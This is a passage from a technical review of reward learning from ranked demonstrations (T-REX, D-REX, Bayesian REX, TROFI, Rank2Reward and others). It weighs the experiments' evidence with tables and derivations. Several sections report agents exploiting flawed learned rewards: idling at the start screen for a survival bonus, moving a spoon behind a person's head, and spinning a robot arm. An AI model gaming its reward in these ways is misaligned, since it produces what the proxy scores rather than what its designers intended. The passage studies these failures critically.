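T-REX can also work without a judge to rank the runs. In another test on the robots, the researchers ranked the runs by when the PPO agent had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The results were similar to those with the true ranking for HalfCheetah, mixed for Hopper, and poor for Ant at stage 2. The paper claims that this version beat both baselines everywhere except on Ant at stage 2, but its own figures for Hopper at stage 3 are 12.6 for GAIL and 11.2 for the time-based version. The order in time was informative because the agent was learning from the true reward and steadily improving, and it would mean little for a learner that had stopped improving.

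### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX doesn't need ranked demonstrations because it ranks runs of a cloned policy by how much random noise they contain. Brown and colleagues cloned the policy from one unranked demonstration for each robot and ten for each game. The runs' true returns fell almost steadily as the noise increased, until they reached the level of random play. The researchers then trained a reward model on the ranked runs, as in T-REX, and trained a PPO agent on the learned reward.

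For the games, they added a baseline that needs no demonstrations at all, a PPO agent that receives +1 for every time step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
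| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The Hopper result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1,574 around a mean of 2,072, and GAIL did better there. Pong was again the exception, with a worse result than before. The demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average, and the D-REX agent lost by 9.5.

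Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, re-ran D-REX on three simulated robots. The average correlation between learned and true reward was 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.62 for Ant and −0.02 for Hopper. When they generated the noisy runs from a different imitation policy, the correlation rose to about 0.8 for Hopper but fell to 0.34 for Ant, so the quality of the reward depended heavily on how the runs were generated. Agents trained on D-REX rewards still beat the best demonstration on all three robots. For this test, however, Chen and colleagues used whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that a user without the true reward could not make.

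They also point out that the ranking loss uses only the order of the noise levels. Take three runs with returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, ranked in that order, and hold the best and the worst fixed. The part of the loss that depends on the middle run is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-(r_2-r_3)}\big),$$

which is lowest when $r_2$ lies exactly halfway between the other two. If the noise levels are 0, 1 and 100 per cent, the loss favours a return for the second run halfway between that of the clean policy and that of random play, although 1 per cent noise hardly matters. A network whose states share features need not follow this pattern exactly. But the loss does add an assumption about spacing that the ranking itself does not contain. Chen and colleagues found that performance usually follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and they fitted the reward to such a curve instead.

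*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later study of Chen's method attributed its extrapolation mainly to the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse, rather than to the form of the reward function. That assumption also limits which runs the learner sees, because noise can make a policy no worse than random play. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) gives the example of a robot that walks backwards, which earns less than one that acts at random.

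### A reward for staying alive

The +1 baseline matters because the sigmoid's output is always positive, so each additional step of survival adds to the agent's return. Even a reward model that always outputs zero would give the agent 0.5 per step after the sigmoid, which differs from the +1 baseline only in scale.

D-REX scored higher than the baseline in six of the seven games. The difference was clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely without playing. The baseline scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, so the learned reward must contain more than a survival bonus in these games. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, however, the baseline reached about three quarters of the D-REX score and beat the best demonstration without using any demonstrations.

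The T-REX paper has no constant-reward baseline, although it used the same sigmoid and the same amount of policy training. Its demonstrations were also weaker. The constant +1 reward scores higher than the best of them in five of the seven games where T-REX did, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider it also beats T-REX, by 5,584 to 3,336, which may explain why inaccurate labels did no harm there. T-REX did far better than the constant reward in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, so those three games are better evidence for the learned reward than the fact that T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games.

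Without further data, D-REX's reward model also often gave the agent a small positive reward just for being alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues solved this by adding four recordings of an idle player for each game and ranking them last. Thousands of ranked pairs had not ruled out this degenerate survival reward because none of them showed that doing nothing is bad. The fix relied on the researchers' knowledge that idleness is a poor strategy in these games.

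### Other restraints on the reward

Neither paper isolates the regularising effect of the ranking from that of other design choices. The T-REX robot experiments average five networks and include a joint-force penalty that rules out some extreme movements whatever the reward model predicts. In the games, masking the score removes an easy shortcut, the sigmoid stops any single state from having a very large reward, and the rule about starting times favours progress.

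D-REX adds more restraints. For the robots, it penalises large weights in the reward models and discards pairs of runs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, because such pairs were often mislabelled. For the games, it holds out a fifth of the segment pairs and stops training when the error on these no longer improves. Any of these measures could account for some of the good extrapolation. To find out how much the ranking contributes, one would have to remove them one at a time, or keep them all and replace the ranking loss.

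The comparison with BCO and GAIL doesn't isolate the effect of T-REX's method either, because only T-REX had the advantage of using the ranking.

The Atari scores in both papers, and the robot scores in the D-REX paper, are also the best of three training runs with different random seeds. If three agents scored 100, 500 and 900, the reported score would be 900, although the average is 500. The same rule applied to the baselines, so the comparison between methods may still be fair. But it makes the trained agents look too good compared with the demonstrations, and someone using T-REX on a task without a known reward could not tell which of the three agents to keep.

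### Keeping the policy close to the data

A reward model that is unreliable on unfamiliar states does less harm if the agent stays away from them. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, combine a T-REX reward with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and never acts in the environment during training. They rank some of the recorded trajectories by true return, train the reward model on this ranking and use it to label every step in the dataset. The policy $\pi$ then maximises the average over the dataset of

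$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2,$$

where $Q$ estimates the long-run learned reward of an action, $a$ is the recorded action in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the policy close to what the dataset contains. The reward model only has to score recorded states, so arbitrary rewards elsewhere never enter the training.

TROFI averaged a normalised score of 85 on 12 datasets from three simulated robots. The same algorithm scored 83 with the true reward, 36 with a constant reward and 25 with random rewards, while behavioural cloning scored 49. The policy constraint alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the learned reward carried information about the task.

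The learned reward's surprising advantage over the true one is partly due to selection. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 5, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the trajectories and reported the best result for each dataset. With the same percentage for all datasets, the learned reward's average score is between 80.0 and 82.3, slightly below the true reward's 82.7. On some datasets, however, the learned reward does better at every percentage tried. Sestini and colleagues found that it made $Q$ easier to estimate in such cases. On one dataset, rescaling the true reward also improved the policy, so the learned reward may have been easier to optimise rather than more accurate.

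Ranking more trajectories did not help. Ranking all of them gave the lowest average of the four shares tested, and ranking 5 per cent, which can mean as few as ten trajectories, did about as well as larger shares. Sestini and colleagues do not explain why. The method also tolerated mistakes in the ranking. When they moved a fifth of the ranked trajectories to random positions, the score on one HalfCheetah dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

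In some tasks, the choice of reward made little difference. In a 3D game where the agent navigates a city, TROFI scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4, cloning 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1. On the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand manipulates objects such as a pen or a hammer, cloning averaged 59 over 12 datasets and TROFI only 11. The true reward averaged 10, so a more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem. Training on the learned reward with a different offline algorithm raised the average to 49, most of which came from datasets recorded by experts.

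## Experiments: separating the ranking from the extra data

In the T-REX experiments, only T-REX received a ranking, and D-REX added new trajectories together with a ranking of them. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the extra trajectories, an experiment has to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly. The closest is a set of small grid worlds in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to T-REX.

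### The same random runs with and without a ranking

The follow-up compares two Bayesian methods. Each draws a large sample of reward functions, in which those that explain the data better appear more often, and then trains a policy on the sample's average rather than on a single best reward. The methods differ in their likelihood, the formula for how well a reward explains the data.

Bayesian IRL assumes a demonstrator who usually picks good actions. The likelihood of the demonstrations $D$ under a reward $R$ is

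$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}},$$

where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures confidence in the demonstrator. Bayesian REX instead multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the ranked pairs, with each predicted return scaled by a confidence $\beta$ in the ranking.

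To compute the IRL likelihood, the learner must find an optimal policy for every candidate reward, which is feasible only in small environments. The Bayesian REX likelihood depends only on the predicted returns of the recorded runs.

Brown and colleagues tested both on 100 random 6-by-6 grids. Each grid had four features that the learner knew, each with a weight that was hidden from it. The demonstrations were 20-step random walks, ranked by true return. Policy loss is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. Possible returns lie between −10 and 10.

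| Method and data | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, random runs | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, random runs with a ranking | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, optimal runs | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal runs ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

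With 30 random runs, the loss was 3.158 for Bayesian IRL and 0.006 for Bayesian REX. Bayesian IRL hardly improved between 2 and 30 runs, so a wider set of unlabelled trajectories barely helped it.

The likelihood explains why. Suppose a walker comes to ten forks and goes right at five of them, although the left path is always worth 0.1 more. With $\beta = 50$, the value in these experiments, a demonstrator who knew the true reward would go right at each fork with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7 per cent, so this sequence of ten choices would have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Under a reward that makes both paths equally good, the same sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, which is tens of millions of times higher.

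Running IRL on random walks as if they were competent demonstrations therefore pushes the learned reward towards zero everywhere, or as close to that as possible if the size of the weights is fixed. Training on a ranking of the same walks pushes the reward away from zero, because a reward that makes all paths equal predicts each comparison no better than chance.

This is strong evidence that the bad runs need a label, but weaker evidence for part (b) of the 2019 claim, that many constraints make a network generalise. The reward had only four weights, and every square shared its features with others, so the learner had little opportunity to overfit to visited states.

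### Good and bad labels

IRL was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it lacked information that Bayesian REX had. Brown and colleagues therefore added a version of Bayesian IRL that learns from both good and bad demonstrations. They gave it the top few and bottom few of 20 ranked runs, labelled as good and bad.

With one good and one bad run, the loss was 1.120. It fell to 0.843 with two of each, then rose to 1.124 with five of each and 2.111 with ten of each. Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006 with the full ranking of the same 20 runs. Unlabelled IRL had a loss of 3.078 on 20 runs, so the lowest loss with the very coarse good/bad labels, 0.843, was almost three quarters lower.

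Surprisingly, the loss more than doubled when the labelled runs increased from four to all 20. This is probably because even the better half of the runs, labelled "good", were random walks. A learner that treats "good" as "close to optimal" will fit a reward that makes those walks look close to optimal. The ranking likelihood doesn't need this assumption, because it depends only on which of two runs is better.

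Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from how the two methods interpret the labels, and part from the finer order. One could separate these two causes by giving Bayesian REX only the 100 comparisons between the top ten and the bottom ten runs, without the 45 comparisons inside each half. Brown and colleagues did not run this test, so we can't tell from their figures how much the order within each half matters.

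### Optimal demonstrations

Bayesian IRL did much better with optimal demonstrations. Its loss was about 0.045 with two of them, whereas Bayesian REX's loss was about 1.8 with two ranked random runs. Two ranked runs provide only one comparison, but an optimal run provides one at every step, because the IRL learner knows the environment's dynamics and can work out what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently. T-REX does not have this knowledge in a game or on a robot.

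The researchers generated random runs for Bayesian REX and ranked them all below the optimal ones. This is the simplest way to make a ranking from noise. Bayesian REX did nearly as well as IRL with up to five demonstrations, but with more, its loss levelled off at 0.034 while IRL's fell to 0.006.

This learner levelled off at more than five times the loss of the one that ranked only random runs, although it had better trajectories. It compared only optimal with random behaviour, so the feature differences tend to point the same way and extra comparisons rule out few new rewards. Differences among random runs are smaller but point in many directions. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that varied ranked trajectories are valuable. With two or five runs, however, the coarse ranking with optimal runs did far better than the full ranking of random ones, which only became the better option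 at about ten runs.

### Scores instead of ranks

The grid worlds also show that a ranking carries less information about the reward than exact returns do. If a judge gave each run's exact return instead of its rank, each run would provide an equation for the four weights. Four runs with linearly independent feature counts would then determine the reward, and the loss would be zero. With five ranked runs, Bayesian REX still had a loss of about 0.4. The result for exact returns is a calculation, not an experiment, but it holds for any reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning also relies on this extra information, fitting rewards to scores by regression.

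A ranking is better than scores when the judge orders the runs correctly but spaces the scores badly. Suppose that three robots cover 1, 2 and 10 metres and a judge awards them 5, 7 and 8 points. A regression on the points will fit the step from 1 to 2 metres as worth twice as much as the step from 2 to 10. The ranking loss doesn't use the points, so the judge's compressed scale cannot affect it. But a judge who makes small random errors on every run will put similar runs in the wrong order, and a ranking doesn't record which comparisons were close.

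Some methods add information about the gaps between ranked trajectories without asking a judge for scores. Chen and colleagues' method fits the reward to a curve of performance against noise, and Li and colleagues' distance-rank method also uses how dissimilar the trajectories are. If these methods do better than D-REX, the extra information about gaps may be the reason, so their results cannot count as support for ordering alone.

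### Changing the objective, then the trajectories

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX the same 12 episodes per game that T-REX had used. They first trained a network to turn the screen into 64 features, then froze the features and used the ranking likelihood to find their weights. Sampling 100,000 rewards this way takes about five minutes on a laptop.

They write that features trained only on the ranking "may overfit to the limited number of preferences", so they also trained the network to predict the player's action, the next state and the time between two frames, and to reconstruct the picture. This is a change from the T-REX paper, published a year earlier by some of the same researchers, which had presented the pairwise constraints as a protection against overfitting.

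Their ablation keeps the episodes fixed and varies how the features are trained. They optimised two rewards from each sample, the average and the most probable. The table gives the higher of the two resulting game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Features from ranking | Features from the other tasks | Features from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
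| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

In Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders, the agent did far worse when the ranking was used only to determine the weights and not to train the features. Both versions used the same trajectories, so in these games the ranking itself contributed something that the extra data did not. In Breakout and Seaquest, training the features on the ranking made little difference. The additional tasks clearly helped in Beam Rider but lowered the score in Space Invaders, so the risk of overfitting to the ranking may have been smaller than the researchers feared.

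The same paper reports the reverse test, which keeps the ranking likelihood and changes the trajectories. In Breakout, a player who never releases the ball scores nothing but can keep the game running for thousands of steps. Under the sampled rewards, this idle play had an average predicted return of 41.2, compared with 13.9 for a partly trained agent that scored 41 points. None of the 66 ranked pairs included an idle player, and longer games had generally been better.

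The researchers then added one idle run, ranked below everything else, and one run by the agent trained on the most probable reward, ranked above everything else. The predicted return of idle play fell to −5.0, and that of the partly trained agent rose to 26.3. These two runs corrected an error that dozens of comparisons had left in place, because they contained a behaviour that the earlier runs lacked. In Seaquest, a single idle segment corrected a similar error.

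The learned reward reflected more than survival. In Beam Rider, a person recorded four runs of exactly 1,000 steps each: one played well, one played badly, one in which the player flew around shooting but avoided hitting any enemies, and one in which the player sought out enemy bullets. Their true scores were 1,092, 396, 176 and 0, and their predicted returns were in the same order, at 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6. In Enduro, the predicted return was likewise higher for good driving than for three kinds of deliberately poor driving of the same length. These tests are small, but they support part (b) better than comparisons between games of different lengths do.

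### Imitation as a ranking game

The line between imitation and ranking is less sharp than the experiments so far suggest. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, show that adversarial imitation is itself a form of ranking. It solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sup_{R}\;\Big(\mathbb E_{\rho^E}[R]-\mathbb E_{\rho^\pi}[R]\Big),$$

where $\rho^E$ and $\rho^\pi$ are the distributions of states and actions that the expert and the learner visit. The reward tries to put the expert as far above the learner as possible, and the policy tries to close the gap. GAIL therefore has a ranking too, with the current learner always below the expert. What it lacks is a place for comparisons between two runs that are both imperfect.

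Sikchi and colleagues replace the widest possible gap with a fixed one. For each pair, their loss asks for a reward of 0 in states and actions from the worse behaviour and a reward of $k$ in those from the better one:

$$L_k=\mathbb E_{\rho^{i}}\big[R(s,a)^2\big]+\mathbb E_{\rho^{j}}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big],\qquad \rho^i\preceq\rho^j.$$

If the only pair is learner and expert, the best reward for an action in a given state depends on its share $p_E$ of the expert's behaviour and its share $p_L$ of the learner's:

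$$R^*=k\,\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_L}.$$

An action that makes up 8 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 2 per cent of the learner's gets a reward of 0.8$k$. An action that only the learner takes gets zero. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the ranking is a tie and every action that either of them takes gets $k/2$, so the reward is constant and the degenerate solution returns. This fits a limitation the researchers report, that their method learns good policies but no reward that could be reused elsewhere. Their guarantee also bounds the difference between learner and expert in both directions, so the basic version aims to match the expert, whereas T-REX aims to surpass the best run.

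This loss also blurs the distinction between ranks and scores. In a complete ranking of $m$ runs, the run in position $j$ from the bottom is the better one in $j-1$ pairs and the worse one in $m-j$. Its average target is therefore

$$k\,\frac{j-1}{m-1}.$$

Minimising $L_k$ over all pairs is equivalent to regression on equally spaced scores. The fifth-worst of ten runs gets a target of $4k/9$, however close it is in quality to the sixth-worst. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss with clean labels, $L_k$ has a finite minimum, but it imposes a spacing that isn't in the data.

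Such details made a large difference in the simulated-robot experiments, where each method learned from one expert trajectory without actions. On the humanoid, the hardest task, the two versions of the ranking game reached 97 and 94 per cent of the expert's return. The best of the other methods reached 78 per cent, and an action-free version of GAIL reached 4 per cent. GAIL and the ranking game both rank the expert above the learner, so that order does not explain the difference. The ranking game also blends expert and learner trajectories and gives them intermediate targets, which makes the reward smoother. In their ablations, Sikchi and colleagues found that these blends helped, as did the fixed-gap loss and controlling the reward's range and how often the reward and policy are updated.

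One of the two versions trains the reward only on the current learner's behaviour, while the other also uses the behaviour of all earlier learners. When the researchers made a hopping robot 20 per cent heavier during training, the version with the longer history recovered faster. When they changed the task to hopping backwards, that version recovered more slowly because the old comparisons were now wrong. More varied data therefore helped when the environment changed, but not when what the demonstrator wanted changed.

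On two harder tasks, turning a pen with a simulated hand and opening a door, every method that used only expert observations failed. Sikchi and colleagues then added ten runs from another agent's training history, ranked by true return, and the ranking game solved both tasks. T-REX, which learned from preferences without the ongoing comparison with the expert, did not reach expert level.

This shows that ranked runs can complement demonstrations, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the ten runs, because both were added together. Some of the runs may also have come close to succeeding. A control with the same ten runs ranked at random would help. The closest available test is on the door task, where the method tolerated at least 60 per cent noisy preferences. If noisy means reversed, most comparisons were wrong, and the benefit must have come largely from the expert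 data or the additional states. If it means replaced at random, about 70 per cent of the labels were still correct, and the ranking may have mattered.

### Ordering the frames of expert videos

A method can also have plenty of ordered pairs and almost no variety. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, learn from videos of successful task performances and assume that each video makes steady progress towards the goal. They sample two frames from a video and train a network $\hat u$ with the Bradley-Terry loss to rank the later frame higher. No judge is needed. With the first frame's value set to zero, the estimated probability that a state $s$ is an advance on the start is

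$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat u(s)}}.$$

A video of 100 frames gives 4,950 ordered pairs, and all of them show an expert on the way to the goal. Yang and colleagues point out that the network may overestimate the reward in other states, and a policy trained to maximise that reward will move towards them. They illustrate this in a maze with two walls, using 20 demonstrations from the top left corner to the bottom right. The network gave high values to regions that the expert never entered, and a learner that always moved towards higher values might not have reached the goal.

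Their remedy is a classifier that estimates the probability $D(s)$ that a state comes from the expert videos rather than from the learner. The complete reward is

$$\hat r(s)=\log p(s)+\alpha\big(\log D(s)-\log(1-D(s))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the classifier. Suppose that the expert is partway through a task, in a state with $p = 0.6$, and the network wrongly assigns 0.99 to a corner that the expert never visits. The ranking terms are −0.51 and −0.01, so the corner looks better. Once the learner has spent time there, the classifier may assign the corner a $D$ of 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, this adds −4.6 and makes the corner unattractive. If $D$ is 0.5 in the expert's state, it adds nothing there.

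The classifier works because it receives data that the videos lack: the states the learner reaches. In ranking-game terms, it adds a second ranking that places the expert's states above the learner's. Ordering frames rules out a constant reward but gives no protection in states that no frame shows. T-REX has somewhat more protection because its worse runs show some unsuccessful behaviour, but it also has no data on states that its agent is the first to reach.

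Yang and colleagues also provide one of the cleaner tests of what ranking adds. They compare Rank2Reward with GAIL, which uses a similar classifier but does not rank frames. On a real robot arm, both methods learned to reach for a target, but only Rank2Reward learned to push an object past an obstacle, open a drawer and draw. In a sweeping task, Rank2Reward cleared everything from the table, while GAIL left 60 per cent of the objects behind. Because both methods used the same videos, the better results came from the ranking rather than from extra data.

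The benefit was smaller in simulation. AIRL, a relative of GAIL, uses exactly the classifier term in the formula above as its reward. Rank2Reward did clearly better than all baselines on four of eight tasks, but AIRL was close behind on reaching, pushing and opening a door. The order helped mainly because the learner could measure its progress when full success was still far off, which aids exploration and has little to do with overfitting.

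### Noise-made rankings and systematic mistakes

Rankings generated with noise add only one kind of variety. D-REX ranks a cloned policy above noisier versions of itself, so the worse runs in its data contain random mistakes, whereas real demonstrators make systematic ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to ILEED, an imitation method that models poor behaviour as uniformly random actions. The paper's own suboptimal data comes from a partly trained agent, whose actions are wrong but still better than random.

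The objection applies to D-REX for a related reason. If a driver cuts every corner, the clone does too, while a noisy clone wanders and cuts fewer. D-REX ranks the clone first, so the higher-ranked runs contain more cut corners and the ranking loss raises the reward for cutting them. Adding more noise levels or more runs repeats the error. A judge could correct it by ranking a careful driver above this one, but noise will rarely produce a careful driver. Even when the ranking is accurate because noisier runs are worse overall, the loss still wrongly rewards cutting corners.

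Pan and colleagues' method needs hardly any ranking. They assume that every demonstrator mixes steps from one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. If two demonstrators contribute equally many steps, and 90 per cent of the first's steps and 10 per cent of the second's are optimal, then nine in ten optimal steps come from the first demonstrator and nine in ten suboptimal steps come from the second. A network that learns to guess who produced each step can therefore sort the steps into two groups without anyone labelling them.

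The method cannot identify which of the two groups is the good one, because the data looks the same if they swap places. The researchers resolved this by asking an expert about five steps, and found that asking about one worked nearly as well. In this setting, the varied data provides almost all the structure, and a single answer from the expert supplies the missing information about order.

The experiments used four simulated robots and six demonstrators, whose share of optimal steps ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. On the four-legged Ant, the method scored 6,085 and ILEED scored 1,428. But ILEED also learns without acting in the environment, so its assumption about random mistakes may not be the main cause of its lower score.

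Two versions of GAIL provide a more useful comparison. GAIL scored 1,387 on Ant when trained on all the demonstrations as if they were expert behaviour, and 5,660 when trained only on the optimal steps. It also improved on the other three robots. Discarding the bad data worked nearly as well as Pan and colleagues' method of using it, and better on three of the four robots when only 5 to 15 per cent of the steps were optimal. When there are enough good demonstrations and they are identified, the bad ones add little, but T-REX is meant for cases where there are no good ones.

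These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers built the data from exactly two policies, as the method assumes, and gave the method the true share of optimal steps. When they doubled that figure in the low-quality test on Ant, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757. People differ in more than how often they follow a common optimal policy, so a single answer would probably not be enough for human data.

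| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, grid worlds | 20 random runs | No labels, good and bad labels, or a full ranking | Policy loss of 3.078, at best 0.843, or 0.006 |
| Brown and colleagues, Atari features | 12 ranked episodes per game | Whether the ranking helps to train the features | Much higher scores in three of five games |
| Brown and colleagues, Breakout | Ranking likelihood | Two ranked runs added | Predicted return of idle play falls from 41.2 to −5.0 |
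| Sikchi and colleagues, pen and door | Expert observations | Ten ranked runs added | Both tasks solved; order and data not separated |
| Yang and colleagues, robot arm | Expert videos | Frame order added to a classifier | Four tasks learned that GAIL failed or left unfinished |
| Pan and colleagues, Ant | GAIL as the learning method | Suboptimal steps removed | Score rises from 1,387 to 5,660 |

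## Experiments: accurate rankings that produce bad rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which Brown of the T-REX team co-wrote, describes reward models that learned from 52,326 comparisons and predict new ones almost perfectly, yet agents trained on them fail at the task. The Breakout reward model that favoured idle play had only 66 ranked pairs from twelve episodes, and two further runs corrected it, so the small dataset could explain that failure.

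Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out preferences but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. A common cause is causal confusion, in which the model relies on a feature that is only correlated with what the judge cares about.

### Tens of thousands of comparisons

The main experiment uses three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and then made it act at random with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, much as D-REX does. The largest dataset has 324 complete runs per task, with every possible pair of runs labelled by true return, without errors.

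The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers. The researchers penalised large weights and stopped training once the validation loss no longer improved, so the model had ordinary regularisers as well as the ranking. They then trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps. The task was easier than T-REX's in one respect. The data included the expert's own runs, so the learner did not have to extrapolate beyond the best run it had seen.

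The table compares the resulting policy with one trained on the true reward. Its last two columns give each policy's return under the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
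| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the fault lay in the learned reward, not the optimiser. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy the agent found higher than the good policy. If the agent had simply failed to find good behaviour, the good policy would have scored higher. A better optimiser would therefore not have helped. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that sampling-based controllers, which choose actions by simulating many candidates rather than following a trained policy, also exploit rewards learned from preferences.

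In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the reward learned from 52,326 pairs gave the good policy 816 and the agent's own policy 191, so the agent's poor result there was a failure of policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward to the simplicity of the task. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. They add that this agrees with the T-REX results for the same robot.

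They also trained on smaller datasets, which contain all the pairs among 40 and 120 runs:

| Pairs (runs) | Reacher: accuracy, success | Feeding: accuracy, success | Itch Scratching: accuracy, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 (40) | 93.9%, 0.040 | 89.1%, 0.057 | 86.9%, 0.000 |
| 7,140 (120) | 96.2%, 0.053 | 96.0%, 0.437 | 91.8%, 0.003 |
| 52,326 (324) | 96.6%, 0.100 | 97.6%, 0.603 | 92.8%, 0.013 |

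More data helped a great deal in Feeding and hardly at all in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose slightly, but the true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest. The Feeding result does not show that the extra pairs helped, because the number of runs grew eightfold at the same time, and most pairs in a complete ranking can be inferred from the others.

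### A spoon behind the head

The Feeding task shows how a reward can be accurate on the data but wrong for the agent. The true reward penalises the distance between spoon and mouth, which is never negative, but the network receives the spoon's position relative to the mouth, whose coordinates can be negative.

Along one axis, let $d$ be the position of the spoon in centimetres, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. This part of the true reward is then $-|d|$. Suppose the network learns the simpler function $d$. The two functions are equal until the spoon passes the mouth. For example, both give −20 at 20 centimetres in front of the face. They therefore predict the same returns and have the same ranking loss for any two runs that stay in front of the face. At 15 centimetres behind the mouth, however, the true reward is −15 and the learned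 one is +15.

In nearly all the runs in the data, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The few exceptions have little effect on a wrong reward function's accuracy. If they decide 2 per cent of the pairs, a function that gets all of those pairs wrong can still score 98 per cent. A held-out test set made in the same way also contains few of these runs. The agent, however, can move the spoon wherever the predicted reward is highest, so it moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward kept rising along this axis at a nearly constant rate, whereas a correct reward would start to fall once the spoon passed the mouth.

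In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but it also gave a slight bonus for angular velocity, because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data. The bonus was harmless at ordinary speeds, but the agent spun so much faster than any run in the data that the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward. In Itch Scratching, the network put too much weight on two joints of the robot's arm, and the agent swung the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

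### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the learning problem one factor at a time, each time examining accuracy, the policy, and how far the policy moved away from the training data. They measured this shift with a classifier trained to distinguish the states and actions in the data from those of the trained policy. Its output gives an estimate of the symmetric KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

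**Distractor features** are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher these include the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates. Policy performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in, and the shift was much larger with them. Removing them raised accuracy only slightly, so a developer checking accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem. In Itch Scratching, removing them reduced the shift from 18.7 to 8.6. It did not help in Feeding, where the shift rose from 4.7 to 7.0. The main error there concerns a feature that does affect the true reward, so a robot given only relevant inputs would still reach behind the head.

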